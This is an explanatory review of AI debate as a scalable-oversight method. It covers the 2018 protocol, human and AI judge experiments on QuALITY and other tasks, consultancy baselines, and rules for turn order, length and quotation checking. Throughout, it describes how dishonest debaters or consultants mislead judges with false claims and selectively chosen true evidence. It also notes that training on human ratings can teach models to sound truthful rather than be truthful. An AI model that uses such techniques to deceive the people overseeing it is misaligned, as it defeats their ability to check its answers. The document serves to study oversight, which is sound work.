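# AI debate for human judges: presenting opposing arguments, and how presentation can mislead

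## What a debate protocol asks of a human judge

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose answers people cannot easily check. Two debaters, usually AI models, argue for different answers to the same question, and a judge, usually a person who could not settle the question alone, chooses between them. The debate protocol is the set of rules that the debaters and judge follow. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*, hoping that each side would expose the other's errors. Debate is part of scalable oversight (called amplified oversight by researchers at Google DeepMind), the study of how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

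### Ratings that people cannot check

Developers train language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People score or rank a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict their scores, and the first model learns to produce outputs that score well. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, point out that if the people scoring cannot tell true outputs from false ones, this procedure teaches a model to sound truthful whether or not it is, even if no one intends to deceive. Developers also use human ratings to test models, so a fault that enters a model because raters missed it in training can also go unnoticed in testing.

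In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) give several reasons why people miss right answers. People may be biased, lack expertise (a malpractice case may call for detailed knowledge of both medicine and law), or lack the mental capacity for a problem such as designing the best transit system. They add that some answers depend on the customs of a particular community, so a judge from elsewhere may get them wrong.

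People make mistakes even on much simpler tasks than judging a debate. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters with web access checked single sentences that Google's Gemini chatbot had written in late 2023 and early 2024, and they misjudged about a quarter of them. An AI rater made fewer mistakes overall, but developers still need human judgement to train and evaluate AI raters.

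### The 2018 game

Irving, Christiano and Amodei set out the simplest version of debate in five steps:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may coincide.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

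The last step makes the game zero-sum, and it means a debater gets no reward for being right unless the judge recognizes it. The judge's instructions can be very short. Irving and colleagues suggest rewarding the debater "who said the most useful true thing". An AI system would learn the game by playing against itself, as programs have learned chess and Go. Once training ends, its developers can stop after the second step and use only the answer.

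Irving and colleagues give the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, a problem the judge had not thought of, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have felt sure after any of these statements and been wrong, so the exchange continues until one debater has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. It does not cover other considerations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers. Irving and colleagues compare the debate to a game of Go between two strong players. A novice cannot evaluate the players' moves but can count the final score, and that one game is evidence about which moves were sound.

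Debate depends on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is true, a dishonest debater keeps facing objections it cannot answer, and training pushes both sides towards honesty. Otherwise, training may produce skilled liars. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings.

They also draw on complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require. A judge with a practical (polynomial) amount of computing can check a proposed solution to any problem in the class NP. By refereeing a perfectly played debate, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, a class that contains NP and that most theorists believe is far larger. Irving and colleagues present this result only as an analogy, and it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. The later *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient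 Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which the honest side can win with limited computation.

A human judge has to adopt some unnatural habits. If Bob makes one attractive argument and one misleading one, and Alice exposes the misleading one, the judge should rule against Bob even though the attractive argument still stands. Short debates depend on this rule, because otherwise Alice would have to answer every argument. The judge should also reward a debater who shows that nobody can answer the question with confidence. Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on work at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, set a stricter standard, under which the judge should stay at 50–50 when neither side has made a complete case, even if one plainly argued better.

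In the 2018 proposal, neither debater has to lie, since both may choose the same answer. Experimenters usually assign one debater the wrong answer to see whether the honest one wins. They also need debaters who are more capable than the judge, and until recently few AI models were. Experimenters usually create an information asymmetry instead, by showing the debaters a text or an image that the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues describe this as replacing "thinks better" with "knows more".

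### Whether people are good enough judges

Irving and Askell considered how well people can judge debates, a question that progress in machine learning could not settle. In their account, debate amplifies a judge's strengths and biases. Judges who can follow an argument they could not have invented, and who drop a bias once someone points it out, reach better answers than they could alone. Other judges welcome any statement that fits their bias, and they will hear more such statements because debaters learn what wins. Irving and Askell suspect that debate helps judges above some threshold of ability and fails below it. They call this only an intuition, and they did not know which side people fall on.

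Language models in 2019 could not hold such a debate, so the two authors proposed experiments with people in all three roles and asked social scientists to help design them. The experiments would test whether the *winning* strategy is honest for a given task and judge. An honest debater's win over a clumsy liar is weak evidence of this, so the debaters need practice at deceiving. The task needs an answer that the experimenters know and the judge does not, a plausible wrong answer, and at least some facts that the judge can check. A judge could not check any claim about a coin toss that only the debaters saw. The debate format also matters. In one informal trial on theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the liar because of a misunderstanding that the honest debater never noticed.

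Models can now argue fluently, but the question about judges remains open. Several researchers founded the nonprofit Sampura Research after leaving Google DeepMind, and its first goal is to build better judges.

### One claim, four displays

How much work the judge has to do depends on what appears on the screen. Jain and colleagues trained an assistant, based on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, that splits a claim into parts. For example, it splits the claim that strawberries are a good source of vitamin C into the claims that strawberries contain vitamin C and that the amount is a significant share of what a person needs each day. The assistant then searches the web, selects quotations, explains its reasoning and states its verdict. Because each step's output is separate, the experimenters could show raters some outputs and hide the rest. Most of the material for four displays comes from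 their sample output on strawberries.

| Display | What the judge sees | What the judge has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | Two searches, one on strawberries and one on the recommended daily amount, each with a handful of web pages and a snippet from each | Find the relevant figures, decide which pages to trust, and reach a verdict |
| Selected quotations (evidence) | Three quotations with their addresses: strawberries have 58.8 mg of vitamin C per 100 g; adults need 40 mg a day; fresh strawberries generally have 5 to 50 mg per 100 g | Compare the figures, notice that two of them disagree, and reach a verdict |
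| Verdict with reasoning | "Accurate", because 100 g of strawberries provides 58.8 mg and an adult needs 40 mg | Check the explanation or accept it |
| Two opposing cases | The case above for "Accurate", beside a case for "Inaccurate": 100 g may provide as little as 5 mg, an eighth of the daily need | Decide which case fits the facts better |

A judge who sees only search results does nearly all the work, and may prefer to ignore them and search again. Quotations save much of the reading but leave the judge to draw a conclusion. Once there is a verdict, the judge can simply agree with it, and the easiest check is the one given in the explanation, that 58.8 is more than 40. A judge who stops there will not learn that another of the assistant's quotations gives a range of 5 to 50 mg, which the explanation omits. The opposing case includes that range, but it doubles the reading, and the judge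 must still decide what "good source" means for a fruit that varies so much.

In her talk *Scalable Oversight*, Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind (2024) said that presentations may be "more or less helpful, but also more or less leading". Leading assistance pushes the judge towards one answer, for example by showing a verdict with reasoning or a confidence score. Jain and colleagues class search results, quotations and opposing cases as less leading.

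Assistance that leads judges toward an answer does no harm when the assistant is right, so researchers separate the items it got right from those it got wrong. Suppose that on the items it got wrong, judges are 60% accurate without help (the unassisted baseline) but only 45% accurate when they see its output. That drop is over-reliance. Under-reliance is the error that remains on items the assistant got right. Jain and colleagues measure over-reliance against the unassisted baseline but under-reliance against a perfect score, so almost any display will show some under-reliance.

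Other researchers define over-reliance differently. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, defines it in the more usual way, as accepting an incorrect AI output. Under that definition, a judge over-relies even if they would have made the same mistake unaided. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) keeps the comparison with unaided judges but makes it item by item, and looks for items that the unassisted majority answered correctly and the assisted majority got wrong. Jain and colleagues acknowledge as a weakness that the measure they use sorts items by the assistant's final verdict, even where the quotations were sound and the judge never saw a verdict.

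### One adviser or two

Researchers test what a second debater adds by comparing debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues introduced. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which has a 50% chance of being wrong. An adviser assigned "Inaccurate" on strawberries would emphasize the 5 mg and omit the 58.8 mg. Michael and colleagues meant consultancy to represent a worst case of training on human feedback, in which one expert has a strong incentive to persuade and no opponent.

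In ordinary consultancy, a judge who always agrees with the adviser scores 50%. In open consultancy, the adviser chooses which answer to defend, so a judge who always agrees scores as well as the adviser does, which can be hard to beat when the adviser is usually right. A protocol that beats ordinary consultancy may therefore still do no better than deferring to a good model. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) chose open consultancy for their experiments in *Confirmation bias* because it resembles a situation they expect in practice, where judges know what the system answered and believe it to be competent.

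*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds a comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer but neither adviser replies to the other. Fact-checking researchers have tested a similar format called contrastive explanation, which gives explanations for and against a claim, as in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023). Jain and colleagues call their pair of opposing cases a debate with one simultaneous turn. Because neither side can respond to the other, this format can show whether a judge benefits from seeing both sides, but not whether lying is harder than refuting a lie.

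### False statements and misleading selections

A debater can mislead a judge with a false statement, such as the claim that strawberries never contain more than 5 mg of vitamin C per 100 g, or with statements that are all true. For example, one of the assistant's sources reports that strawberries have about four times as much vitamin C as blueberries. If a debater offers only this comparison as proof that strawberries are a good source, it sounds strong but doesn't settle the question, because the judge doesn't learn how much vitamin C blueberries contain or how much a person needs. Quoting only the bottom of the 5 to 50 mg range misleads the judge into thinking strawberries are a poor source.

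In the first experiment by Irving and colleagues, two AI debaters saw a handwritten digit and took turns revealing single pixels of it to a judge, in this case an image classifier. They could not falsify a pixel, but a dishonest debater could choose pixels that would mislead the judge. In an illustration from OpenAI's announcement, *AI safety via debate* (2018), the digit is a 5 and Alice reveals pixels along its lower curve, which make it look like a 6. Bob answers with pixels from the top right corner, where most sixes have none.

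Software can catch an invented quotation by comparing it with the cited page, and Jain and colleagues ran such a check on their assistant's output. They still warned raters that the quoted evidence might be "untrustworthy, insufficient, or irrelevant". The check cannot find a passage that the assistant left out. A judge with time to search, or an opposing debater with a reason to look, has to read the rest of the page to find it. The judge must then recognise that the missing fact matters, and decide whether a fruit with anything from 5 to 50 mg per 100 g still counts as a good source.

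## When opposing arguments help a judge who cannot see the source

An opposing debater roughly doubles what the judge has to read, so a debate is worth running only if judges decide better with it than with a simpler method. Many experiments on this question use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Judges cannot work out the plots from general knowledge, but careful readers of a story agree on most of the answers, so experimenters can score the judges' choices.

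### Judges who could open the story

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers to play the debaters. Each question had two options, the right answer and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers. A writer who had the full story argued for one option in up to 500 characters and attached one to three short quotations. Writers earned 10 cents each time a judge chose a right answer they had argued for and 50 cents each time a judge chose a wrong one, so they had good reason to make the wrong answers convincing.

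The judges were 194 online workers, who had 90 seconds to consult the whole story. They alternated between three displays: the story alone, the story with both sides' quotations, and the story with the quotations and the arguments. With the story alone, they answered correctly 62.5% to 70.2% of the time, depending on how the experimenters had selected the incorrect option. Adding the quotations raised accuracy to between 72.3% and 74.0%. With both the quotations and the arguments, accuracy was between 67.7% and 71.7%, no higher than with the quotations alone.

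Of 91 judges who answered a survey afterwards, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. Ignoring them made no clear difference to accuracy. Parrish and colleagues suspected that the format was too short, because the writers had not seen each other's arguments and so could not rebut them.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation later the same year. Ten new writers produced a counter-argument to each of the original arguments. The judges, the best 16 of a trial group of 32, had up to five minutes with the story for each judgement. They were right 74.8% of the time without arguments, 72.8% with the opening arguments, and 72.2% with the counter-arguments as well. None of these differences was statistically significant. The experimenters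 then changed the scoring so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure. Under this scoring, judges gave about 4.9 right answers for each wrong one, both without arguments and after reading the counter-arguments.

### Judges who saw only quotations

Michael and colleagues did not let the judge read the story. Nineteen people served as debaters and judges, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team and six of the researchers. Debaters could write up to 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions, stated a probability for each answer after every round, and chose when to stop. A consultant working alone had twice the allowance, so the judge could see the same amount of text per round in both formats.

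Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). No group of judges answered without help, but in 91% of debates the judge started out between 45% and 55% sure, so unaided accuracy would have been close to chance.

A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability they gave the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who said 50% at the outset and stopped would score −1. One who finished 95% sure of the wrong answer would score about −4.3, before any penalty for extra rounds. Debate judges averaged −0.89 and consultancy judges −1.24. The average consultancy judge would have scored higher by saying 50% at the outset and stopping, because the adviser conveyed too little information per round to make up for the penalty.

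The experiment had loose controls. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but devised the consultancy condition only in June, and the participants changed over those months. They ran extra checks for this, but a 10-point gap at p = 0.04 is still modest evidence.

The researchers also tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as the debater and the consultant. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so adding a second debater did not make them more accurate. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story as people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was repeated. It also rarely misled judges, who were right 87% of the time when a GPT-4 consultant argued for the wrong answer and 74% when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4.

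A few months later AI debaters did much better. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which the judge again could not see the story and GPT-4-Turbo played both debaters. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and a second copy of it picked the one most likely to persuade the judge. Each debate ran for three rounds and 900 words, and software marked which quotations matched the story. The 21 human judges had passed a training and selection phase, and they made 953 judgements in the final test.

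| Judge | Debate | Consultancy | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| AI model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

Human judges did significantly better with debate than with consultancy, both when they read a finished transcript (p = 0.001) and when they could question the debaters (p = 0.048). Khan and colleagues read the transcript of every case that a human judge got wrong. In debates, the usual cause was that the honest debater argued poorly, often because it had chosen poor quotations. In consultancies, the judge had usually failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the key quotation.

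The same team asked whether more persuasive debaters would help or harm the judge. They measured persuasiveness by how often an AI judge picked a debater's answer, which doesn't require knowing which answers are right. Twenty debaters, built from four language models with different amounts of selection and revision, argued against one another. The team converted the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a player rated 100 points higher is expected to win about 64% of games. Each debater received one rating for arguing right answers and another for arguing wrong ones. Debaters were generally more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters that were more persuasive overall. When copies of the same model debated each other on new questions, the AI judge was more accurate with the more persuasive models.

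With consultants, by contrast, the judge's accuracy fell as they became more persuasive. Michael and colleagues had seen a similar pattern on a small scale when replacing GPT-4 with skilled people as the arguers raised accuracy in debate and lowered it in consultancy. Both results suggest that debate becomes more useful as models improve at arguing. But the models in the 2024 experiment had been trained in ways that favour honesty, and Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the result would hold for a model that tried to deceive.

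### Why the results differ

The experiments from 2022 differ from the later ones in several ways at once.

| Experiment | What the judge could read | Length of the debate | Accuracy with debate | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one turn | Quotations, and the whole story for 90 seconds | One argument for each answer | 67.7–71.7% | Story and quotations without arguments, 72.3–74.0% |
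| Parrish and colleagues, two turns | Quotations, and the whole story for up to five minutes | One argument and one counter-argument for each answer | 72.2% | Story and quotations without arguments, 74.8% |
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | Quotations only | 2.7 rounds on average | 84% | Consultancy, 74% |
| Khan and colleagues, human judges | Quotations only | Three rounds | 88% | Consultancy, 78% |

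Access to the story is one likely cause. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge who can skim a story may learn more from it than from the debaters' excerpts, and so give the arguments little attention. A judge who cannot see the story has to rely on the debate. The earlier judges had room to improve, since people who read without a time limit get about 89% of QuALITY's hard questions right.

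The number of turns probably matters less. The second turn did not help in 2022, and *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), which introduced double consultancy, found AI judges equally accurate with one-turn and two-turn debates. Michael and colleagues, however, thought an open-ended debate would discourage lying, because the opponent might always get another chance to reply.

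Time limits do not explain much either. In pilot tests for the single-turn experiment, judges who saw arguments did about as well with 60 seconds as with 120, and the five-minute limit in the two-turn experiment did not change the outcome.

The comparison condition may matter most. In both 2022 experiments, the judges without arguments still saw quotations chosen by two opposing writers, so the experiments tested whether arguments added anything to evidence from both sides. Michael and colleagues and Khan and colleagues instead compared debate with consultancy, in which the judge has evidence from only one side, and half the time that side is wrong. They therefore tested whether two-sided advice beats one-sided advice. It is possible that judges need to hear from both sides but gain little from the arguments once they have both sides' quotations. Neither of the later experiments included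 the condition that would settle this, in which judges without the story see both sides' quotations and no arguments.

Double consultancy, in which two consultants argue opposing sides without replying to each other, comes closest to debate. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, an AI judge got 56.7% of the harder questions right with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with a debate. On the easier questions, the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%. Hearing both sides accounted for more than half of debate's lead over a single consultant on the harder questions and nearly all of it on the easier ones.

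Consultancy is also a weak baseline because a person could instead ask the model for its own answer. In the 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues, an AI judge that could read the stories answered 92.5% of the questions correctly. A person who accepted that model's answers would probably have done at least as well as the human judges did with debate. But debate is meant for situations in which nobody can assume that the model will report what it knows.

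### The debaters as a search tool

A judge who cannot see a text will benefit from anything that finds the relevant passages, so some of debate's apparent benefit may come from retrieval. Debate's advantage on QuALITY weakens when the judge can see the passage, and Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) conclude in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that some of the gain came from finding evidence rather than from checking answers better.

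In the single-turn experiment of 2022, quotations improved accuracy but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues found that the most common failing in lost debates was poor choice of quotations, which is a failure of search. They also accept that their results depend on quotations the judge can trust, since a dishonest debater could otherwise invent a different story to fit its answer.

But the amount of text quoted cannot explain the difference between debate and consultancy. In the experiment with human debaters, judges were right more often in debate, even though they saw less of the story. Consultants quoted 402 characters of new text per round over 4.0 rounds, while debaters quoted 362 per round over 2.7 rounds. By the end, judges had seen 5.8% of the average story in consultancy and 3.5% in debate.

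Judges' accuracy depended on which passages reached them. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, they had failed to extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. An opposing debater would have had a strong incentive to present it. Michael and colleagues also suggest that when an opponent with access to the story leaves a claim unchallenged, the judge can give that claim more weight without seeing a quotation for it, though they did not test this effect separately.

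So the objection is partly right. On these tasks, much of a debater's work is searching for what the other side left out, and a single search tool biased toward one answer does not do this. None of these experiments compared debate with a neutral search tool that looks for passages relevant to both answers. That simpler option is worth trying first when the main problem is a long document.

### Tasks with nothing hidden

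Researchers also hope that debate will let a judge supervise a model that reasons better or knows more, even when both can see the same material. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), with only AI models as judges. They used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. The other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, had no hidden article, and one of them included images that everyone could see. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were the same model or one of three weaker ones.

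Judges did better with debate than with ordinary consultancy on every set of questions. They did clearly better with debate than alone only when an article was hidden from them, and even then they did worse than judges who could read it. Where nothing was hidden, debate gave weaker judges a small advantage or none. Kenton and colleagues warn that consultancy is probably an easy baseline to beat, for the reason given above. They also suggest that AI judges are badly prepared for the task, because developers train models to answer questions directly and seldom to weigh two sides of an argument.

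They then let the model choose its side. In open consultancy, the AI judge was equally likely to accept the model's answer whether it was right or wrong. In open debate, one debater argued for the answer it chose and an opponent argued for the other. The judge did a little worse than in open consultancy when the model chose correctly, and much better when it chose wrongly.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose, with invented figures, that an opponent lowers the judge's accuracy by 3 points when the model is right and raises it by 30 points when the model is wrong. The opponent then improves the judge's overall accuracy only if the model is wrong on more than 1 in 11 questions. If accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, the opponent is worth having at a lower error rate.

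#### People without a hidden text

Results from AI judges may not apply to people. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited 507 people for experiments in which the debaters had no private document. The debates covered little-known developments in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of biological molecules). Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposing statements for three turns each. Judges chose between the statements before and after the debate.

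In the group that judged alone after a debate on the same statements, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). It fell slightly after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The rise is encouraging, but its size is uncertain because the debate group started below 50%, and simply guessing again would have moved its accuracy back towards 50%. Two other groups read the same kind of debate and then discussed it with other judges. Before the discussion, their accuracy had risen by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was significant after correction for the number of tests.

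The debaters still knew more than these judges. Claude had learned about mirror life in training, and most of the public has never heard of it, so the model's training can give it the same kind of advantage over a lay judge as access to the hidden story. Carro and colleagues similarly suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. Many of their AI judges already knew the answers and gained little. Before any debate, GPT-5.2 was right 84.9% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 85.3%. After debate, GPT-5.2 rose to 90.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell to 79.0%, though the fall was not quite statistically significant.

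#### Critics who can tell right from wrong

In work published in May 2026, Elasky and colleagues looked for a way to predict when debate will work when nothing is hidden from the judge. All their judges were AI models, so the results do not show how people would do. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. A strong model, the proposer, wrote a solution and argued for it. A second copy of that model, the critic, decided whether it agreed and argued for its own view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared debate with open consultancy, which uses the same proposer but no critic and is a fairer baseline than ordinary consultancy.

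They scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy can be high even for a judge who approves everything. If 70 of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all 100 is 70% accurate but catches no errors. Macro-F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct solutions and one for wrong ones. The F1 for wrong solutions combines the share of the judge's rejections that were justified with the share of wrong solutions that the judge rejected. The judge who approves everything gets 0.82 for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones, so their macro-F1 is only 0.41.

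| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Problems solved alone (debater / judge) | Change in macro-F1 with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 (not significant) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | +14.0 points |
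| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | +15.7 points |

In every pairing the debater solved more problems than the judge, yet debate helped in only three of the five. Among the programming pairs, the size of the gap in solving ability did not predict whether debate helped. Qwen3.5-35B outscored its judge by 13 points but its criticism did not help, while the larger Qwen model's criticism helped with a lead of less than 9 points.

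Elasky and colleagues found that the critic's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones was a better predictor of success. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better at this than the judge was when it saw only the problem and the solution. In the other two, the critic and judge were about equally good, so the judge had nothing to gain from the critic's arguments.

How the judge responded to the critic also mattered. In the successful pairings, judges treated the critic's objection as a claim to check. If a critic named an input on which a program fails, for example, the judge could work through that case. In the unsuccessful pairings, judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and treated the disagreement as one more opinion to report.

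Where debate helped, most of the benefit came from catching errors. The share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions they rejected hardly changed. Nearly all the gain came from the critic's first statement, and later rebuttals made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and Elasky and colleagues call theirs a hypothesis, but it fits the QuALITY results, where a debater who has read the story can tell the right answer from the wrong one and a judge who has not can do little better than guess.

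### When to expect a gain

If the judge has time to read the source, it is better to let them read it. The web pages on whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C are short and open to anyone, so a judge of that question is in much the same position as the judges of 2022. Quotations from both sides would probably provide most of the benefit, and the arguments might add nothing. Debate is more useful when the source is too long, too technical or too confidential for the judge to use, such as a company's internal records or a large body of code.

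The debaters also have to know something that the judge does not. Researchers can test this before building a full debate by having the model and the unaided judges each mark a set of answers as right or wrong, using answers whose correctness is already known. Elasky and colleagues recommend this check for AI judges. It is sensible for human judges too, although nobody has yet shown that it predicts their gains from debate. If the model is no better than the judges at spotting wrong answers, a second copy of it is unlikely to help them.

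Judges need some way to check what they hear. In the QuALITY experiments they had quotations they could trust, and in the programming experiment they could test a critic's example against the code. The people who judged debates about mirror life and similar topics had neither. Individual judges were right only 57.6% of the time after a debate, and the best method of pooling several judges' votes reached 65.3%. The questions were different, so the missing quotations may not explain the lower accuracy, but a practitioner who cannot supply checkable evidence has little reason to expect results like the 88% accuracy reported in 2024.

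The gain also depends on what the debate replaces. In both experiments, human judges who could not see the text gained about 10 points from a debate compared with a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In an experiment with an AI judge, the advantage of debate over two advisers who never reply to each other was under 4 points. Replacing a model that is honest and nearly always right with a debate may lower accuracy, because the opponent will sometimes talk the judge out of a correct answer.

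## Setting the order, length and rules of the exchange

Whoever runs a debate must choose who speaks when, how much each side may write and what counts as evidence. A poor choice can give one debater an advantage unrelated to being right. Much of the evidence on these rules comes from AI judges, whose weaknesses sometimes differ from people's.

### Who speaks when

In a sequential debate, the two sides take turns, so in every round the second speaker has already read the first speaker's argument. The second speaker gets an extra chance to attack and has the last word. In a simultaneous debate, both sides write at the same time and see each other's arguments only after the round ends.

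Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, measured the advantage of speaking second. Four AI models debated one another on 145 questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas, and a weaker model judged. Each pair of models held 290 sequential debates and took turns at opening. In five of the six pairings, the second speaker won significantly more than half the debates. The study had no human judges, and because the questions had no agreed answers, it cannot show how often speaking order would lead a judge to a wrong answer.

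Speaking first can help too. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), a theoretical paper, notes that the first speaker may gain by setting the terms of the discussion. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), AI models discussed moral dilemmas in turn and tried to agree. When OpenAI's GPT spoke first and Anthropic's Claude third, GPT steered more than 70% of the dilemmas towards one verdict, but the effect disappeared when Claude spoke second. *When Order Matters* (2026) also reports a first-speaker bias, in teams of three models that decide by majority vote. Neither set-up has an outside judge, and a model trying to reach agreement may go along with whoever spoke before it. These findings don't contradict the second-speaker result, but they show that nobody should assume which speaker the order will favour.

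Simultaneous turns remove the problem, which is why Carro and colleagues chose them for their 2026 experiments with human judges. But they slow the argument, since the opening round contains no rebuttals, and neither side can answer what the other writes in the last round.

Even in a simultaneous debate, one argument has to appear above or beside the other. Experimenters can swap the positions, so that half the judges read the case for "Accurate" first and half the case for "Inaccurate". This works only if the two arguments in a round don't reply to each other. Carro and colleagues could not swap the text in their sequential debates without making the exchange incoherent, so they changed which model went first instead.

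Controlling for the position of the answers seems to matter more with AI judges than with people. Khan and colleagues showed each debate to their AI judges twice, swapping the positions the second time, and the weaker models often changed their answers. Human judges showed little position bias when they had a debate to read, and more when they had only the question and the two answers. A person's second judgment of the same debate would be influenced by the first, so for people the experimenter assigns positions at random, which takes almost no effort.

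### How much each side may write

A word limit stops a debater from winning by writing more. Khan and colleagues ran a tournament, judged by GPT-4-Turbo, in which debaters aimed for 100, 200 or 300 words per argument. Longer arguments won more often. Without controlling length, the researchers could not tell whether a change to a debater had improved its arguments or only lengthened them. They then asked for 100 words and rejected any argument under 70 or over 150. Software has to enforce such a limit because models overshoot, sometimes by as much as 70 words.

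The tournament had no human judges, so it doesn't show that people also favour longer arguments. With human judges, the usual reason for a word limit is that their attention is limited. Carro and colleagues allowed 100 words a turn in their experiments with human judges, half of what they had allowed when an AI model judged. A limit also makes comparisons fair. Khan and colleagues gave a consultant 300 words a round and each debater 150, so judges read the same amount in both conditions. Short turns can make arguments vague, because a debater may not have room to define an unfamiliar idea.

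Rebuttal rounds are meant to stop false claims from going unanswered, but the evidence that they help is weak. They made no measurable difference in the 2022 experiments or the 2026 programming debates. Khan and colleagues tried up to six rounds with AI judges, which did best after one or two. GPT-3.5-Turbo became much less accurate in longer debates, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed about the same.

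They still used three rounds with human judges, so that a debater could criticise its opponent in the second round and defend itself in the third. They also fixed the number of rounds in advance, since Michael and colleagues had found that people who can end a debate tend to end it too early. At 150 words a turn, each extra round adds 300 words of reading.

### Checking quotations

A judge who cannot see the source cannot tell whether a quotation is invented. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, debaters marked their quotations, and software labelled each one verified if it matched the source story exactly and unverified if it did not. The judge was told to trust only verified quotations.

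The researchers compared three versions of the debate, with AI models in every role: quotations alone, arguments alone, and both together. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone. It was least accurate with arguments alone, because debaters could lie more easily when the judge had no quotations to check. None of the experiments with human judges who couldn't see the story made this comparison. The result fits the single-turn experiment of 2022, in which quotations helped people with access to the story but arguments did not. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments because they thought people would find a debate without them unnatural to read.

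It is safer to delete a quotation that fails the check than to label it as unverified, because some AI judges gave weight to unverified quotations even after being told to ignore them. A check that requires an exact match will also reject a quotation with one mistyped word, but the debater can correct it and resubmit.

Quotation checking needs a source that both sides accept. Khan and colleagues suggest that debates in other fields will need other kinds of evidence, such as simulations in mathematics and experimental data in physics. They also point out that a model may have learned things in training that it cannot easily cite.

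### Questions from the judge

In a study by Khan and colleagues, human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were exactly as accurate as those who read a finished transcript, even though questions should focus the debate on whatever the judge is unsure about. When an AI model asked the questions, AI judges became less accurate.

Letting judges ask questions also has drawbacks. Each judge needs their own live debate, so several judges cannot read the same transcript. A question can also reveal what the judge is thinking. In the debates that Michael and colleagues collected, judges often wrote that they were leaning towards one answer, and a debater who reads this knows which belief to reinforce or attack. Questions matter more in consultancy, where no opponent challenges the adviser.

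### OpenAI's experiments with human debaters

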